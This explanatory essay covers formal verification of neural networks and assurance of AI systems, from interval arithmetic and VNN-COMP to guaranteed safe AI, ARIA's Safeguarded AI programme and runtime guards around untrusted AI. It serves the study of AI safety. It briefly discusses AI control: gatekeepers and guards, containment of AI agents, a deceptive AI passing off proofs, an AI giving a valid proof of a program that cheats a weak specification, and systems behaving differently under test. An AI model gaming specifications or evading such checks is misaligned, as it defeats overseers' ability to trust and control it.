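*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The network's output is *h*₁ − *h*₂. Suppose that a negative output would be dangerous, and we want to prove that it never happens.

A quick method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity could have. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ is too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 1. The output must therefore be between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove what we want. An output of −1 would require *h*₁ to be 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and *h*₂ to be 1, which happens only if *x*₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not rule out this contradiction because it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary separately.

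Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the output is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂,

which is never negative. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is never negative either. Every pair of inputs belongs to one of these cases, so the proof is finished.

A verification method is sound if every property it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or shows that the property doesn't hold. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a property, we don't know whether the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose. According to *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter on neural network verification, incomplete methods are typically sound.

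Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the bounds but doesn't complete this proof. After seven rounds of halving both ranges, interval arithmetic can prove that the output never falls below −0.01. More rounds, no matter how many, can't prove that it never falls below 0, because the output is exactly 0 whenever *x*₂ is 0 and the bounds are always slightly loose.

Splitting by cases takes more computation as networks grow. Each unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Our network has only two, because the sum in *h*₁ is never negative. Ten units can have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern tools therefore use branch and bound. They calculate rough bounds first, discard the cases where those bounds are good enough, and split only the rest. This often saves a lot of work, but the number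 of cases can still grow exponentially.

### What people have proved about real networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. There were 45 networks, each with 300 units. For most of them, the researchers proved that the network would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The proofs covered whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

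The same networks are still a standard problem for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which seven tools tried to prove or refute properties of many networks. The table gives four examples.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
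| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of an image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

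These are the sizes of the problems, which the tools did not necessarily solve. But Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues had reported in 2020 that their method could handle VGGNet16 for small changes to particular images. GPT-3, a language model from the same year, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16.

Even when a network is small enough to verify, a proof about an image covers only that image and slight variations on it. People also simplify networks to make them easier to verify. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one of the usual components. These transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Even a perfect proof about a small transformer would support conclusions about a full-sized one only by analogy.

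Dividing a network into parts can make larger problems manageable. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, 2025) reports that this method solved nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools in a trial with seven networks and 140 properties. In our small network, we could prove that the first part always makes *h*₁ at least as large as *h*₂, and then that the second part never gives a negative output when that is true. It takes skill to find a statement about the middle of the network that is both provable and strong enough to be useful.

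Verification tools can be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earned ten points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers usually did not know the right answer, so when tools disagreed, a tool that reported that a property failed had to produce a working counterexample for its answer to be accepted. If every tool wrongly reported that a property held, this rule would not catch the mistake. Kaulen and colleagues list SoundnessBench, a set of problems for testing the tools themselves.

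### Shorter proofs through understanding

We can also prove the result for our small network without splitting it into cases. Since *x*₂ is never negative, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least as large as *x*₁ − *x*₂. So *h*₁ is at least as large as *h*₂, and the output cannot be negative. Understanding why the network behaves as it does lets us replace a search through cases with this short argument.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, which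 used different amounts of insight into how the networks worked.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's main structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

There are about 17 million possible inputs. The researchers studied the weights and found that the networks gave more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copied whatever they attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. The second strategy therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers and could draw conclusions about the rest.

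The guarantee weakens because no explanation is complete. Whatever the researchers could not explain looked like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst effect that noise could have. Suppose ten unexplained parts of a network each shift the output up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the shifts largely cancel and the total is typically about 0.3, but if nothing is known about the directions, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. In larger networks, the worst case can quickly grow until the proof guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge.

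A short proof was unnecessary here because a computer could run every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, so only a short proof would be possible. That proof would also have to guarantee something other than average accuracy, because a network that is right 95.3% of the time could still fail on the few inputs that matter most.

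*Evaluating Explanations (2025)* recommends the method as a way to judge explanations of a network. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. The paper names two later studies that used the method. In one, Wilson Wu and colleagues examined small networks trained on a problem in group theory. For 45% of the networks, they proved that accuracy was at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. This is progress in understanding small networks, but it is very far from a safety proof for a large one.

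### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to check what an AI system does without proving anything about its inner workings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
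- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

Suppose an AI system sets the power of a water heater once a minute, from 0 to 1. In the world model, power *u* raises the temperature by at most 3*u* degrees in that minute. Under the specification, the water must never exceed 90 degrees. When the water is at *T* degrees, the verifier permits a setting only if *T* + 3*u* ≤ 90. Water that starts below 90 degrees will then stay at or below 90, whatever the AI system proposes, and there is always a permitted setting, because *u* = 0 adds no heat.

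If a faulty valve lets in boiling water, the tank overheats even though the proof is correct, because the world model left out the valve. If the tank bursts at 85 degrees, the specification was wrong. Engineers would have to notice both possibilities themselves.

The main objection to the proposal is that the world model and the specification still rest on expert judgement, and both are much harder to write for an AI system that talks to millions of people than for a water heater. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and even a perfect model of physics would not be enough by itself to determine whether a molecule is toxic. One of the stronger kinds of world model they describe has been fully audited by human experts.

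One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. This bound is useful, but somebody has to supply ε. For a system that acts once an hour for a year, 99.99% confidence would require an ε of at most about one in 88 million. It is hard to see where such a figure could come from except expert judgement or a very long record.

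For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This avoids having to predict people, but a list broad enough to be trustworthy may include so much that nobody can prove the system safe. Interval arithmetic has the same drawback.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. On this view, such models become more feasible as systems become more dangerous. But a system planning harm needs to predict only one course of events well enough to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible one. A system can also cause harm by accident, without predicting anything accurately.

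Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A reviewer could ask why the heater's model has no valve, but would struggle to find the same omission in a panel's verdict of "safe". The reply justifies writing world models but does not show that anyone can make one good enough for a general-purpose AI system.

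*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares the guaranteed safe AI proposal with how engineers develop critical systems such as flight controls. It divides that work into eight steps and finds that the proposal explicitly covers three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system against them. The proposal omits, or at best leaves implicit, the search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

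They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, although the industry uses very little formal proof. The failures came from the requirements themselves. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before two fatal crashes. If this account is right, better proofs would have prevented few of those accidents. Proof could still be important for AI, because engineers can verify flight software with reviews and tests when they understand how it works, and they have no comparable understanding of a large neural network.

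### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple also directed a programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

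The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. General AI models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

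The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become an adviser. In that month's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme has £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' subjects include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The programme now aims mainly to prove properties of systems that AI helps to build or attack, and less to guarantee the behaviour of the most capable AI models. This aim is more modest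 but more achievable, because engineers already know how to write many of the specifications.

There is good evidence that proof works for this kind of software. In an earlier US military research programme, red teams attacked real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, whose software included formally verified components. Ammann reports that these components, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood the attacks.

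### When AI systems write the proofs

Formal proof has been rare mainly because it takes so much work. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the effort tends to grow faster than the program.

AI systems could greatly reduce this effort without anyone having to trust them. A proof assistant is a program with a small part, called the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows fixed rules. The kernel rejects a wrong proof whether it comes from a professor or a deceptive AI system. Finding a proof can take years while checking it takes minutes, so people can hand the search to AI systems and keep control of the checking.

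A proof assistant's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the given formal statement. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first translated the problems into formal language. A mistake in translation would have produced a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is easy. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. ARIA argues that proofs are harder for an AI system to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true for a good specification, but with a bad one the system can give a valid proof for a program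 that does the wrong thing on every input.

Ammann expects that as proofs take less effort to produce, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. Her programme is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. A tool that displayed the empty list would expose the bad sorting specification. It would help less with a specification such as "the model gives no useful help to someone making a weapon", because it takes an expert to judge whether each example violates it. When proofs take less effort, people are also more tempted to choose whichever property is easiest to prove.

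People must also be able to confirm that a proof applies to the system they are assessing. When a developer updates a verified model, the proof covers the new version only if the update did not affect anything the proof relied on.

### Simpler guards around an untrusted system

In their report on AI and dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They would rather trust the AI component as little as possible and add a guard, a simpler component that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and intervenes if something is wrong. Engineers can verify the guard by ordinary methods because they wrote it and understand it.

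In one of their examples, an AI system flies a drone within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. As long as this guard works, the drone stays inside, however badly the AI system flies. The water heater's verifier is also a guard of this kind, so the two proposals overlap. They differ mostly in ambition. A guard needs only a simple, cautious description of safe conditions, just as a reactor's protection system can rely on a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow without a detailed model of the core.

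Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. An autonomous shuttle bus has to recognise pedestrians on public roads, but not on its own fenced track.

Guards are much harder to build when they need to perceive the world. To check whether a self-driving car is about to hit someone, a guard has to detect the person, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have made the same mistakes. A simple emergency brake avoids some of this problem, but it deals mainly with collisions from the front and may brake when it shouldn't.

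Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also recommend several different defences. A weakness shared by the defences limits the benefit, as it does with separate arguments for the same claim, and some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Testing cannot feasibly establish that the defences fail independently. They conclude that different defences probably make a system much safer, but do less to increase confidence in a particular failure rate.

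Guards on a general-purpose language model work best when they restrict its actions. A developer can verify that a program blocks payments above a limit, or keeps a model off a network, without understanding how the model works. No simple program can determine whether a paragraph of chemistry advice is dangerous. Developers use other AI models to filter such text, and those models need assurance too.

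The developer in the invented example could use a proof for one part of its safety case, the claim that people would use the model only with the tools and permissions that its tests had covered. The developer had 2% doubt about this claim. If a proof that the access controls enforce those limits removed that doubt completely, the minimum confidence that the case supports would rise from 87% to 89%. The remaining 11% of doubt concerns dangers the developer may not have listed, what the old model could do, and what has changed since, none of which proof can yet settle.

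The table compares proof with the other kinds of support for a safety claim.

| Support | What it can show | What it assumes | What would reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | A mechanism that kept an earlier system safe should also protect the new one | People have identified the right mechanism, and no difference defeats it | A measured difference that weakens the mechanism |
| Agreement | Several qualified people reach the same conclusion | They share no serious error, and would have objected to an unsafe system | Disagreement from experts with other evidence; a poor record on questions with known answers |
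| Testing | The system behaved acceptably in the cases tried, which limits how often it fails in similar use | Tests resemble real use, testers notice every failure, and the system does not behave differently under test | A failure in use; better tools that bring out a hidden ability |
| Safety case | How a claim follows from stated evidence and assumptions | The list of dangers is complete, the evidence is good and each step holds | A defeater that nobody can answer; an incident that the case did not consider |
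| Proof | A precisely stated property holds in every case that the mathematical model covers | The model matches the real system, the property is the one that matters and the checker works | An event that the model says is impossible; harm from a system that meets its specification |
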